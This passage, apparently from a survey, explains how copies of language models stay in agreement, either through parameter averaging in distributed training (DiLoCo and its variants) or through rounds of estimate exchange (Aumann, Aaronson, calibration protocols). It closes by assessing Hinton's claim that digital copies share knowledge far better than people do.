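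A likely reason is that some parameters matter more than others. Disagreement between copies changed predictions most in the parts of the model that read tokens in and write them out, followed by the early layers. Averaging the outer gradients of just these parts, which contain 43% of the parameters, gave a perplexity of 19.2. At 200 Mbit per second, the chips could then compute 82% of the time, compared with 66% when copies averaged all their outer gradients in pairs.

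Some disagreement between copies may be harmless or even useful. Koneputugodage's team cites a 2021 study by Lingjing Kong and colleagues, which found that local averaging worked as well as global averaging once the consensus distance was below a certain threshold. Bringing the copies much closer gave no further benefit, and a large distance could help late in training.

### Training without a global average

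*NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) replaces global averaging with averaging within random pairs of copies, every 50 local steps. Each copy moves along its pair's average update, with momentum, and part of the way towards the pair's average parameters.

Kolehmainen's team also mixes the copies during the local steps. Each copy is split into stages on different machines, and each batch of text takes a random route through the stages. It might use the first half of one copy and the second half of another. The team suspects that this keeps the copies similar, since each stage has to work with stages from the other copies.

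NoLoCo's results were close to DiLoCo's and often slightly better. With 16 copies of a 6.8-billion-parameter model, perplexity on web text was 16.6 for NoLoCo, 17.3 for DiLoCo and 15.7 for standard training. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 23.4, 23.2 and 18.8. NoLoCo's copies exchanged updates twice as often as DiLoCo's in these runs, though only in pairs. On 32 machines, NoLoCo was four times as fast with links of 100 Mbit per second but had almost no advantage with links a thousand times faster.

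Kolehmainen's team also predicted from a simplified model of training that the spread of the copies' parameters would be proportional to the learning rate. In their experiments, the correlation between the two was 0.91 to 0.97. This suggests that lowering the learning rate brings copies closer together. Engineers normally do this towards the end of training anyway, and the copies then converge without ever synchronising exactly.

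NoLoCo's reliability is less clear. When Koneputugodage and colleagues built their own version without the random routes, it reached a perplexity of 22.7 with NoLoCo's published settings, worse than DiLoCo's 18.7. With DiLoCo's settings, training failed. They suspect that the random routes are important and that NoLoCo's form of momentum lacks a useful step, but they didn't test either explanation. Their own method of averaging in pairs was more stable, but going from 8 to 16 copies raised its perplexity from 19.4 to 22.2, more than twice the rise for DiLoCo.

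### Copies that move at right angles

Larger groups are harder to average partly because each copy moves in its own direction. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the copies' outer gradients were nearly orthogonal (at right angles to each other). If one copy moves one unit north and another one unit east, their average is half a unit north and half a unit east, a move of 0.71 units. If M copies each move a distance R at right angles to each other, their average has length R/√M, so averaging 16 copies leaves a quarter of the length.

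The copies may still have a small part of their movement in common. The rest may be random, and averaging should remove it and leave the shared part. But the shared model takes much smaller steps than any of the copies did, and the steps shrink with every copy added, so engineers have to retune the outer optimiser for each group size.

Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this with radial-directional averaging, which averages lengths and directions separately. Suppose one outer gradient is 3 units north and another is 5 units east. Their plain average is 2.9 units long. Radial-directional averaging takes the average length, 4, and the average direction, north-east, and moves the model 4 units north-east. The extra data needed for the lengths is less than 0.05% of the total.

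The team compared the methods on a 2-billion-parameter model:

| | Plain averaging | Radial-directional averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 8 copies, text tests | 54.1% | 54.4% |
| 8 copies, image tests | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| 16 copies, text tests | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| 16 copies, image tests | 28.2% | 33.6% |

The runs in the right-hand column still used plain averaging for the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, because the copies' changes there were often not at right angles to each other. Radial-directional averaging can't recover anything that cancelled out. It mainly enlarges the outer step by the right amount for the size of the group, so a larger outer learning rate might have achieved some of the same gain.

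### Choosing when to synchronise

Drift changes during training, so a fixed number of local steps may be too many at one stage and too few at another. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, let the number vary. After each round, their method computes two quantities from the M outer gradients:

D = average squared length of the outer gradients

C = M × (squared length of their average) / D

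D measures how far the copies moved, and C measures how well their movements agreed. C equals M if all copies made the same move, and 1 if they moved equal distances at right angles to each other. The method shortens the next round if D is unusually high for the amount of training done or if C is unusually low, and tries a longer round if both look normal.

In a test with eight copies of a 215-million-parameter model, AutoLoCo synchronised 73 times over 50,000 steps, while DiLoCo synchronised 100 times. AutoLoCo's final error was slightly lower than DiLoCo's, at 2.784 compared with 2.802. Data-parallel training had the lowest error of the three, at 2.723.

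Better timing did not explain the lower error. In a separate test with four copies, varying only the length of the rounds gave an error of 2.831, slightly worse than DiLoCo's 2.825. The error fell to 2.812 only when He's team also adjusted the outer optimiser to the length of each round. A longer round represents more training, so the totals from earlier rounds should fade more with each update. If a round is one and a half times the usual length at the same learning rate, the momentum setting β falls from 0.9 to 0.9^1.5, or about 0.85, and the outer learning rate is multiplied by about 2.2, up to a preset limit. DiLoCo used settings from earlier work, so some of AutoLoCo's advantage may come from better tuning.

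There are theoretical limits to how much synchronisation copies can skip. In 2021, Blake Woodworth and co-authors worked out the best that any method can guarantee when M copies communicate R times and each computes H gradients in between. They assumed a convex error whose slope changes smoothly, and copies that all draw on the same data. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, one part of the remaining error is the smaller of

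L × B² / R² and σ × B / √(H × R)

Here L is how sharply the slope can change, B is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters, and σ measures the noise in the gradients. The first quantity shrinks only if the copies communicate more often. The second shrinks as each copy takes more steps, but adding more copies doesn't reduce it.

Suppose LB² and σB are both 1. With 10 rounds of 100 steps, the two quantities are 0.01 and 0.032, so this part of the error is 0.01. Taking ten times as many local steps leaves it at 0.01, while doubling the number of rounds cuts it to 0.0025.

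On the hardest problems of this kind, one of two extreme strategies is therefore about as good as any other. Either the copies stay together and combine their gradients, H from each copy, into one very accurate shared step per round, or a single copy trains alone. Training apart and then averaging is not guaranteed to beat the better of these two.

Language models seem to be easier than these worst cases. The DiLoCo run with 100 local steps had about 190 rounds, and a model trained for only 190 shared steps, however accurate each step was, would almost certainly be far worse than the one DiLoCo produced. This result isn't guaranteed in general, so engineers have to find out by experiment how many synchronisations a particular model can skip.

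### When averaging fails

The copies discussed so far all began with the same parameters. Averaging two networks that trained from different random starts usually gives a useless network, even if both do the same task equally well.

A network's units, the small calculators inside it, have no fixed order. Suppose a network has two units. The first outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs to get the absolute value of x, so 5 and −5 both give 5. The units' input weights are 1 and −1.

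A second network computes the same function with the units in the opposite order, so its input weights are −1 and 1. Averaging the two networks gives weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x, even though both original networks worked perfectly.

The units in a four-unit layer can be arranged in 24 orders, and for a layer with 1,000 units the number of possible orders has more than 2,500 digits. Networks trained from different starting points have practically no chance of ending up with the same order.

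To test whether two networks can be averaged, researchers mix their parameters in different proportions, such as 90:10 and 80:20. If the error stays low at every proportion, the networks have linear mode connectivity. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained an image network for a while, made two copies and trained each on the same data in a different order. Copies made at the very start of training usually couldn't be averaged, but copies made a little later could. For small networks, the first few per cent of training was enough. This helps explain why DiLoCo works, since its copies keep returning to a common starting point before they drift far apart.

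Git Re-Basin, a 2022 paper by Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues, showed that networks trained from different starting points can sometimes be averaged. The method matches units that do similar jobs in the two networks, then reorders one network's units to line up with the other's. In the two-unit example, it would swap the second network's units, and the average would then work. Ainsworth's team did this for some image networks with no increase in error at any weighted average of the two, though the larger networks had to be many times wider than usual. The paper also gives a counterexample in which no reordering helps. Two companies' language models often differ in size and design, so their parameters don't correspond one to one.

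People who merge models today therefore mostly combine versions of one original. "Model soups", which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, average several versions that received different further training. The averaged model is often more accurate than any single version and takes no more compute to run. TIES-Merging (2023) handles cases where training moved a parameter in opposite directions in different versions. It drops the smallest changes, picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. For changes of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, a plain average gives 0.17, while TIES-Merging gives 0.35.

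The Decoupled DiLoCo team tried TIES-Merging and several other recent methods for combining copies of the model during training, but plain and radial-directional averaging both did better. The team suggests the other methods did worse because they are meant for models that have trained separately for a long time on different data, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo merges part of the model at almost every step.

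### Does drift cause lasting damage?

Even if the averaged model predicts text well, drift might leave flaws that appear only later. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) claim to have found such flaws. They used nanochat, an open-source program that trains a small chatbot from start to finish for about $100. The 550-million-parameter model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then learns from dialogues and example answers (post-training).

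They trained one model with data-parallel training throughout, one with eight DiLoCo copies throughout, and one with DiLoCo for pretraining and data-parallel training afterwards. These were the final scores:

| Test | Data-parallel | DiLoCo | DiLoCo, then data-parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 43.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
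| School word problems (GSM8K) | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

The first two tests are multiple choice, normally with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Both models that began with DiLoCo did no better. Switching to data-parallel training after pretraining didn't help, and Acker and colleagues concluded that DiLoCo had caused "irreversible representation drift". They think the copies came to represent words differently, so averaging them produced a model that could predict text but had muddled internal representations. They didn't measure the representations, so this is a hypothesis.

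A simpler explanation is that the DiLoCo model was already worse after pretraining. It scored 0.179 on a broad set of tests, compared with 0.207 for data-parallel training, and its error was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. A small model that starts post-training behind may never learn to answer multiple-choice questions, and its scores would then be no better than guessing.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* makes a similar reply. Its team argues that post-training doesn't close gaps from pretraining, so a distributed method has to match data-parallel training from the beginning. They gave the same post-training to three 5-billion-parameter models that had done about equally well in pretraining:

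| Test | Data-parallel | Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo, with simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 21.4% | 18.6% | 18.3% |
| Exam questions in many languages | 42.3% | 43.3% | 42.4% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 23.8% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 22.0% | 22.6% | 22.0% |

The team describes the models as comparable, and nothing here resembles the collapse in the nanochat study. But both Decoupled DiLoCo models scored about three points lower on the harder exam questions, while scoring 12 and 5 points higher on word problems. Such a large difference between the 12-point and 5-point gains, from two runs of the same method, suggests that the scores are noisy.

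AutoLoCo's tests on a larger model also suggest that time apart isn't the only cause of the damage. In these tests, He and colleagues trained eight copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a finished model from Meta, on dialogues. Ordinary DiLoCo scored 15.2% on a programming test, compared with 25.6% for data-parallel training. AutoLoCo scored 22.6%, even though its copies synchronised less often than DiLoCo's, 49 times instead of 65. Much of DiLoCo's shortfall in this case therefore came from how it applied the averaged updates. However, Llama's pretraining didn't use DiLoCo, so this experiment can't show whether drift during pretraining leaves hidden flaws.

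A better test would pretrain a DiLoCo model and a data-parallel model to the same error, then give both the same post-training. If the DiLoCo model still did worse, higher pretraining error could not be the reason.

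## Agreeing on beliefs through conversation

Averaging parameters usually doesn't work for models from two different companies, because their parameters don't correspond. Averaging also changes nothing for copies of a finished model, since their parameters are identical and only their contexts differ. In both cases, the systems can still come to agree by telling each other what they believe.

Agents may need a great many bits to send each other all their evidence, and the receiver can't always use it. For example, a doctor can't easily convey to a diagnostic program what she felt when she examined a patient's abdomen, or read the million records the program learned from. Economists and computer scientists have therefore studied what happens when agents exchange only their estimates.

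### Aumann's theorem

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two agents who meet three conditions must give the same probability to a claim, even if they have different evidence for it.

The agents must start from a common prior. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to every possible situation before it has any evidence. Agents with a common prior differ only in what they have learned since.

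The agents must update by Bayes' rule, which fixes how far each piece of evidence should move a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have. A test comes up positive ten times as often for people with the disease as for people without it. A positive result should raise a patient's probability of having the disease from 0.1% to about 1%.

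Finally, their estimates must be common knowledge, as the two generals' plan of attack had to be, but they don't need to know each other's evidence.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice puts the probability of rain at p and Bob puts it at q. Consider all the situations consistent with what is common knowledge between them. Alice's evidence varies across these situations, but her estimate is p in every one, so the probability of rain over the whole set is p. The probability is also q, by the same argument applied to Bob. Since p and q are both the probability of rain over the same set under the same prior, they must be equal.

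### Announcing estimates in turn

Agents with different evidence usually start with different estimates. Once they announce these, each learns something about the other's evidence and may revise its estimate. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that agents who keep announcing their latest estimates in turn always end up with the same one, provided the number of possible situations is finite.

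Suppose a parcel is in one of nine lockers, all equally likely. Lockers 3 and 4 are refrigerated, and two agents, Alice and Bob, want to know the probability that the parcel is in a refrigerated locker. Alice's records show whether it is in lockers 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Bob's show whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's records divide up the lockers. The parcel is actually in locker 1.

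1. Alice knows that the parcel is in lockers 1–3, one of which is refrigerated. She announces 1/3.
2. Bob knows that it is in lockers 1–4, two of which are refrigerated. Alice's number rules out only lockers 7–9, which he had already ruled out, so he announces 1/2.
3. Alice can now tell that Bob's records show lockers 1–4, because otherwise he would have announced 0. She already knew the parcel was in 1–3, so she repeats 1/3.
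4. If the parcel were in locker 4, Alice would have known it by now, since that is the only locker in both 4–6 and 1–4. She would have announced 1. Bob therefore rules out locker 4 and announces 1/3.

Alice's number never changed, but repeating it gave Bob the information he needed.

Usually both agents have to speak before they agree. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and both estimate the total payment. Alice's coin pays $2 for heads and lands heads, while Bob's pays $1 for heads and lands tails. When Alice announces her estimate of $2.50, Bob can work out that her coin landed heads and that the total is $2. But Alice still expects $2.50 until Bob replies.

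### How long the conversation lasts

A proof that a conversation will eventually end in agreement is of little use if it could take centuries. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that it need not take long. He had set out to prove the opposite, as an explanation for why honest, rational people could go on disagreeing.

Aaronson counts two agents as agreeing if their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, they must come within ten percentage points of each other at least 90% of the time. He proved that agents who announce their estimates in turn need at most

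1 / (δε²)

messages, which is 1,000 in this case. The limit doesn't depend on how much the agents know. It is the same for two agents who have each read one page as for two who have each read a library, whereas agents who want to agree exactly may have to exchange everything they know.

The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all possible situations. Suppose Bob's estimate is 0.5, and a message from Alice will move it to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The square is 0.25 before the message and averages (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26 afterwards. The rise of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 change in the estimate. In general, if the agents still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square can't exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

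This works because a rational agent can't predict which way its own estimate will move. If Bob expected his estimate to be higher tomorrow, he should raise it today. Robin Hanson drew a consequence from this that Aaronson illustrates with a forecast about quantum computers. Bob puts the chance of useful ones by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. If both are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, perhaps 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. Most people would expect him to move only a few points at best.

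The messages can be very short, even though an exact estimate might have a great many digits. In Aaronson's method, the agents imagine a listener, Charlie, who shares their prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own, so both agents can work out his estimate. Alice then reports only whether her own estimate is well above Charlie's, well below it or close to it, which takes two bits. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), but Aaronson proved this with a constant of 3,072, which he did not try to reduce. At ε = δ = 0.1, the upper bound is about three million messages.

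For N agents who can't all talk directly, he gives a procedure that needs of the order of

Nd² / (δε²)

messages, where d is the diameter of the network. Ten agents with a diameter of 2 need about 40,000, leaving out constants. Many of these messages could probably travel at the same time.

The two agents must take turns, so 1,000 messages would take at least 100 seconds over fibre to the far side of the Earth, or 5 ms within a building. If each agent were a language model that took ten seconds to compose a message, the conversation would last nearly three hours.

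These are upper limits, and the locker puzzle took only four messages. Aaronson constructed a case in which agents who take turns announcing their estimates need almost 1/ε² messages, because each message settles one disagreement and creates another. But another procedure settles that case in two messages. In that procedure, the agents send their evidence with more and more random noise, so the last items leave hardly any disagreement. He could prove only that, under any procedure, some cases need on the order of log(1/ε) bits, which is about three bits when ε is 0.1.

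### The cost of thinking

So far, the agents have had unlimited computing power. If a situation consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, a perfect Bayesian needs a probability for each of the 2^10,000 possible situations and must revise these probabilities after every message.

Aaronson replaced this with sampling. His agents can work out the quantity in question for any situation, and they can draw random examples of what the other agent might know. Alice draws examples of what Bob might know, and for each one she draws examples of what Bob would think she might know. She continues this way, with one level for every message. She then uses these examples to estimate what a perfect Bayesian would announce.

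Sampling gives only approximate answers, so when Alice's estimate is very close to the line between two possible messages, a tiny error could make her send the wrong one. Aaronson therefore has even perfect Bayesians add a little random noise to their messages. The conversation still ends in agreement within 2/(δε²) messages, and nobody reading the transcript could tell the limited agents from the perfect ones.

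The time this takes doesn't depend on the number of facts, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for very loose agreement, with ε and δ both one half, the method needs more than 2^36,864 sampling steps, a number with over 11,000 digits. Aaronson expected later work to reduce this. He also pointed out that real agents would probably do better, since they may be able to imagine directly what someone who said certain things is likely to know.

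### Calibrated predictors

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by requiring only a form of calibration from the agents, a much weaker condition than perfect reasoning. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

Collina and colleagues study a setting in which a doctor and a diagnostic model discuss one new patient each day and learn the true diagnosis afterwards. Each one's predictions must be calibrated even when we group the days by what the other said just before. For example, on the days when the doctor says 40% and the model answers 60%, about 60% of the patients should have the disease. They call this conversation calibration and give an efficient method for adding it to any existing model, whatever the other party does.

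If both parties meet this condition, then on at least a 1 − δ share of days they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This is Aaronson's limit, and the proof is similar, except that it tracks the forecasters' squared error. On days when the model rightly corrects a forecast from 40% to 60%, the average squared error falls by 0.2², or 0.04. As long as the two differ by more than ε on more than a δ share of days, each round lowers the overall error by more than ε²δ. The error can't fall below zero, which limits the number of such rounds. The same argument shows that conversation makes the forecasts more accurate, and that longer conversations improve them more.

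Instead of stating probabilities, each party can just name the treatment it thinks best. They count as agreeing when each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than its own. The limit is then 1/(εδ) rounds, however many diagnoses are possible. At ε = δ = 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. The method also works for larger groups without any member having to speak more often, although each round takes longer because there are more speakers.

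Perfect Bayesians with a correct common prior satisfy conversation calibration automatically, so Aaronson's two-agent result follows as a special case. For other agents, the guarantee covers most days in a long series but does not ensure agreement on any particular day. The agents also have to learn the right answers so they can correct their forecasts. So the guarantee suits a hospital or a weather service better than two AI systems discussing whether a new kind of reactor is safe.

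### Agreement without accuracy

Agents can agree without pooling what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have a random bit, 0 or 1, and want the probability that the two bits differ. Each announces 50% whatever their own bit is, so they agree at once and would learn nothing by repeating their estimates. If either sent the bit itself, the other would know the answer. Two software agents predicting whether a program will crash would have the same problem if it crashed only when two settings clashed and each agent could see just one of them.

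For agreement to be accurate, the estimates must convey the information that matters. They do, for example, when the agents' evidence is independent once the answer is fixed, as Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck showed under some further conditions. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a positive result from a different test for the disease that 0.1% of people have, and the tests have unrelated errors. Alice announces 1%. Bob infers that her test was positive, combines it with his own and announces 9%. Alice infers that his test was positive too and moves to 9%, the figure they would have reached by showing each other the results.

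Rafael Frongillo, Eric Neyman and Bo Waggoner proved a similar result for evidence made up of substitutes, which roughly means that each piece is less useful to an agent that already has the other. A second weather forecast is usually a substitute for the first. The two random bits are the opposite, since each is useless until combined with the other, when they determine the answer.

*Collaborative Prediction* gives a condition that doesn't require a prior. The condition is that whenever some model using both agents' information can beat a constant guess, a model using only one agent's information can also beat it, even if only slightly. When this holds, agents that learn well enough from their own data and take account of each other's last prediction end up about as accurate as the best model that uses both sets of data. The random bits don't meet this condition, because together they determine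 the answer, but neither alone improves on guessing 50%.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues also show that, for any prior, perfect Bayesians who reach agreement through their procedure are at least about as accurate as the best linear function (weighted sum) of everything both agents know. This doesn't guarantee any improvement for the random bits, since the best weighted sum there is a constant 50%.

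### How bad agreement can be

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ask how much agents can lose by stopping when they agree. Alice and Bob each observe something and exchange messages, and then a third party, Charlie, chooses an action. All three get the same reward, at most 1. Let k be the smallest number of bits that would let Charlie always choose the best action.

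In some constructed cases, Alice and Bob immediately agree on which action seems best but earn no more than 2^(−k/2), although k well-chosen bits would have led them to the action that is actually best. If k is 10, they earn at most about 0.03.

The agents could keep talking until the action they agree on will never change, which Bedaywi and colleagues call lasting agreement. This guarantees them a reward of at least 2^(−k/2), but it can take a number of rounds proportional to n, the number of things each agent might have observed. With a million possible observations, that is on the order of a million rounds, whereas an agent could have reported its observation directly in 20 bits.

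Bedaywi and colleagues instead design the messages around the decision, without aiming for agreement. An algorithm sorts each agent's possible observations into a small number of classes, chosen so that any short conversation would earn about the same reward if each agent knew only the class of its observation. The agents then report their classes. If a procedure with k bits can earn a certain reward, this method can come within ε of it using about 2^(O(k))/ε² bits, where O(k) means some fixed multiple of k, and the number of bits doesn't depend on n. They also prove that no efficient method can in general avoid exponential growth in k if it has to find perfect decisions, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

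Their method assumes less structure than the weak-learning condition in *Collaborative Prediction*, which already implies that a short, useful procedure exists. But the designer needs a full description of the problem, including the probability of every pair of observations, and the running time grows with n. That is feasible for drones that choose among a few thousand sensor readings, but not for two language models with long documents in their contexts, which have far too many possible observations to list.

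### Where priors come from

Aaronson concluded that the amount of communication needed to agree doesn't explain most disagreement, and that the unrealistic part of Aumann's theorem is its assumption of a common prior. Many familiar explanations of disagreement depend on people having different priors. For example, two people may read an ambiguous sentence differently, but if they shared a prior, they would have started with the same probabilities for each reading.

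Some argue that rational agents should have a common prior anyway. Suppose Alice and Bob have different priors because they had different teachers. Before they met their teachers, their priors were the same, so the lessons are just evidence each received. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson apply this reasoning to earlier and earlier influences until only the genes are left. But if Alice learns that she would hold the opposite opinion with different genes, that may be a reason to be less confident in the one she has.

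Hanson developed this into an argument about where priors come from. An agent can have beliefs about how it got its prior. Hanson uses the term "pre-prior" for the probabilities an agent gives to the priors that it and others might have received. If Alice thinks chance could just as easily have given her Bob's prior and Bob hers, she has no reason to trust her own more. The two can rationally keep different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from. Alice might believe, for instance, that a more reliable process produced hers.

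Aaronson isn't persuaded that all rational agents must share a prior. He suggests that a Sunday school teacher is partly giving five-year-olds a prior, rather than helping them update one over all possible religions. He also asks what could determine a shared prior. Human genes can't, he argues, because the prior would have to cover the possibility of being an extraterrestrial, and extraterrestrials should then share it too. One proposal is to give higher probability to simpler experiences, meaning those that a shorter computer program could produce. But the program's length depends on the programming language, and the choice of language is arbitrary. Finally, he argues that Alice can work out what she would believe with Bob's prior without having any reason to adopt it. He concludes that there may be more than one rational prior, though not that all priors are equally rational.

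Copies of one AI model differ only in their contexts, so they come much closer to a common prior than any two people do. They are still far from ideal Bayesians, and may give different probabilities when a user rewords the same question. Models from different developers differ because of their training data, their design and their random initial parameters. If two models disagreed only because of their initial parameters, Hanson's argument would apply almost literally, since each could just as easily have started with the other's. A difference in training data gives them something to argue about, because one set of data may be better than the other.

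### Many agents, many objectives

Agents without a common prior can still reach agreement, but the known procedures take far more messages. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some of whom may be people, who must come within ε of each other on M different objectives with probability at least 1 − δ. The first version of the paper gives a procedure that needs of the order of

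MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible situations in a task. Unlike Aaronson's limit, this grows with what there is to know. Forty yes-or-no facts make about a trillion situations, so the first term alone comes to over four trillion messages for two agents with one objective. The second term grows very fast with the size of the group. At ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.3 million for two agents and 100 billion for ten, leaving out constants.

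The same version proves that some cases need at least on the order of MN² × log(1/ε) bits. For ten agents and ten objectives at ε = 0.1, that is about 3,300 bits, less than a short email. The gap between the two figures is enormous, so the number of bits needed to agree without a common prior is largely unknown.

The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), stresses that once M or N is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality can remove this overhead. That is true, but the lower limit is modest for machines. A million agents with one objective would need about 3.3 trillion bits in total, or 3.3 million each if divided equally. A machine sending 100 million bits per second could send its share in a thirtieth of a second, while a person talking at 39 bits per second would need almost 24 hours.

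### Averaging opinions

Agents could also skip the reasoning and average their beliefs. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, every agent repeatedly replaces its belief with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' beliefs. Han and colleagues' tests of language models combined votes using a version of this rule with a cut-off added.

Averaging takes little computation, but it ignores what an agent's estimate implies about the evidence that agent has seen. If Alice and Bob each have one positive test and start at 1%, they will stay at 1% however many times they average, whereas Bayesian agents would reach 9%. Averaging can never take a group outside the range of its members' starting beliefs, even when their combined evidence justifies it.

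The speed depends on the pattern of who listens to whom, as with the contraction factors for parameters. The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson studied groups whose members listen mainly to others like themselves. Suppose two equal groups start with average beliefs of 30% and 70%, and every agent gives a weight w to the other group's average and 1 − w to its own group's. Each round multiplies the gap between the groups by 1 − 2w:

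| Weight on the other group | Share of the gap left after each round | Rounds until the groups are about one percentage point apart |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 35 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 183 |

In all three cases, every agent hears from every other, so the network's diameter is 1. Aaronson's limit for Bayesian agents would therefore be the same in each case, because a Bayesian agent learns all it can from a message, regardless of who sent it. Averaging agents take longer to agree because they give little weight to strangers' beliefs.

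Golub and Jackson also worked out when averaging leads a large group to the truth. If each agent starts with an independent estimate that is right on average, the errors cancel as the group grows, but only if every agent's influence shrinks towards zero. Suppose a hub gives half its weight to itself and divides the rest equally among the other agents, each of which gives half its weight to itself and half to the hub. The hub's starting estimate then makes up half of the final consensus however many other agents there are, so even with a million of them, the group's typical error is half that of a single agent working alone.

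## What weights, internal states and words carry from one system to another

Copies of a model that average their parameters send each other billions of numbers, far more than the few digits at a time that agents send when they share only their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, argues from this difference that digital minds share knowledge far better than people do.

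### Hinton's argument

In a 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People pass on knowledge in sentences. A sentence contains perhaps 100 bits, and people are lucky to transfer 10 bits per second.
2. A digital network can run on many machines at once, with exactly the same weights on each.
3. These copies can study different data and then share what they learned by averaging their weights. They can average a trillion weights, and they transfer trillions of bits per second.
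4. Brains can't do this. Everyone's neurons work and connect slightly differently, so one person's connection strengths would be no use to anyone else.

Geoffrey Hinton concluded that digital minds are "billions of times better than us at sharing information". Two weeks earlier he had said millions, according to the abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. In another interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits, but he gave no speed.

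The ratio depends mostly on the speed of the link. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights come to 16 trillion bits. Sending them takes about an hour and a half at 3 Gbit per second, a realistic speed between data centres. That speed is 300 million times 10 bits per second, so the ratio falls between Hinton's two figures. Trillions of bits per second are realistic inside a data centre, where many links run in parallel.

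The figure for people is about right. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a paper by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that *Mindmeld* quotes, puts human information throughput at about 10 bits per second. Using the higher estimate of 39 bits per second for speech would change the ratio by only a factor of about four.

The fourth premise holds for many digital minds as well as for brains, because averaging the weights of two companies' models generally fails too. The advantage Hinton describes applies to copies of one model.

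### Bits sent and bits learned

The weight changes a copy sends to other copies can take up far more bits than the new knowledge they contain. When volunteers trained Covenant-72B over the internet, each copy read nearly 12 million tokens per round. If a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 200,000, or 17.6 bits, so the text contained at most about 210 million bits. The resulting changes to the copy's 72 billion parameters, at 32 bits each, came to 2.3 trillion bits. The copy can't have learned more from the text than the text contained, so at least 99.99% of those bits were not new knowledge.

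Even after compression, each update was about 16 billion bits, or 75 times the size of the text. Sending the text instead would have used far less bandwidth, but every participant would have had to train on everyone else's text. With 17 participants and 20 minutes of training per round, that would have added 5 hours and 20 minutes to each round.

Averaging weights therefore saves computing time but uses more bandwidth. It is a little like having 16 colleagues do your reading and getting most of the benefit yourself. People can't do this, so Hinton is right that the copies have a huge advantage, but the number of bits transferred is a bad measure of it.

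The amount a model can store is also limited. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters could hold about 3.6 trillion bits. If each synchronisation delivered a trillion bits of new knowledge, the model would reach that limit during the fourth.

Averaging also dilutes what only one copy has learned. If one of 1,000 copies raises a weight by 0.5 and the rest leave it alone, the average rises by 0.0005. What many copies have learned is diluted much less. Averaging therefore differs from another picture Hinton has used, of 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

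A 100-bit message can be very useful to a listener who already knows a great deal. For example, a driver who knows the city can replan a whole day's deliveries after hearing only "The bridge is closed." The speaker has also picked out the one fact that matters, whereas a weight update contains everything that training changed.

### Do deployed copies learn at all?

In his abstract for *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton says chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person because instances of a model average their weight changes. This fits training, but deployed instances usually have fixed weights, so they have no changes to average, however many conversations they hold.

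A Korean opinion article, OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), makes this objection, arguing that learning happens mainly when a developer prepares a new version. It says chatbots seem to learn from users only because a program stores earlier conversations and puts them back into the context. The article also raises the possibility that one server's data would lower a weight while another's would raise it. This objection is weaker because training settles such conflicts by averaging at every step.

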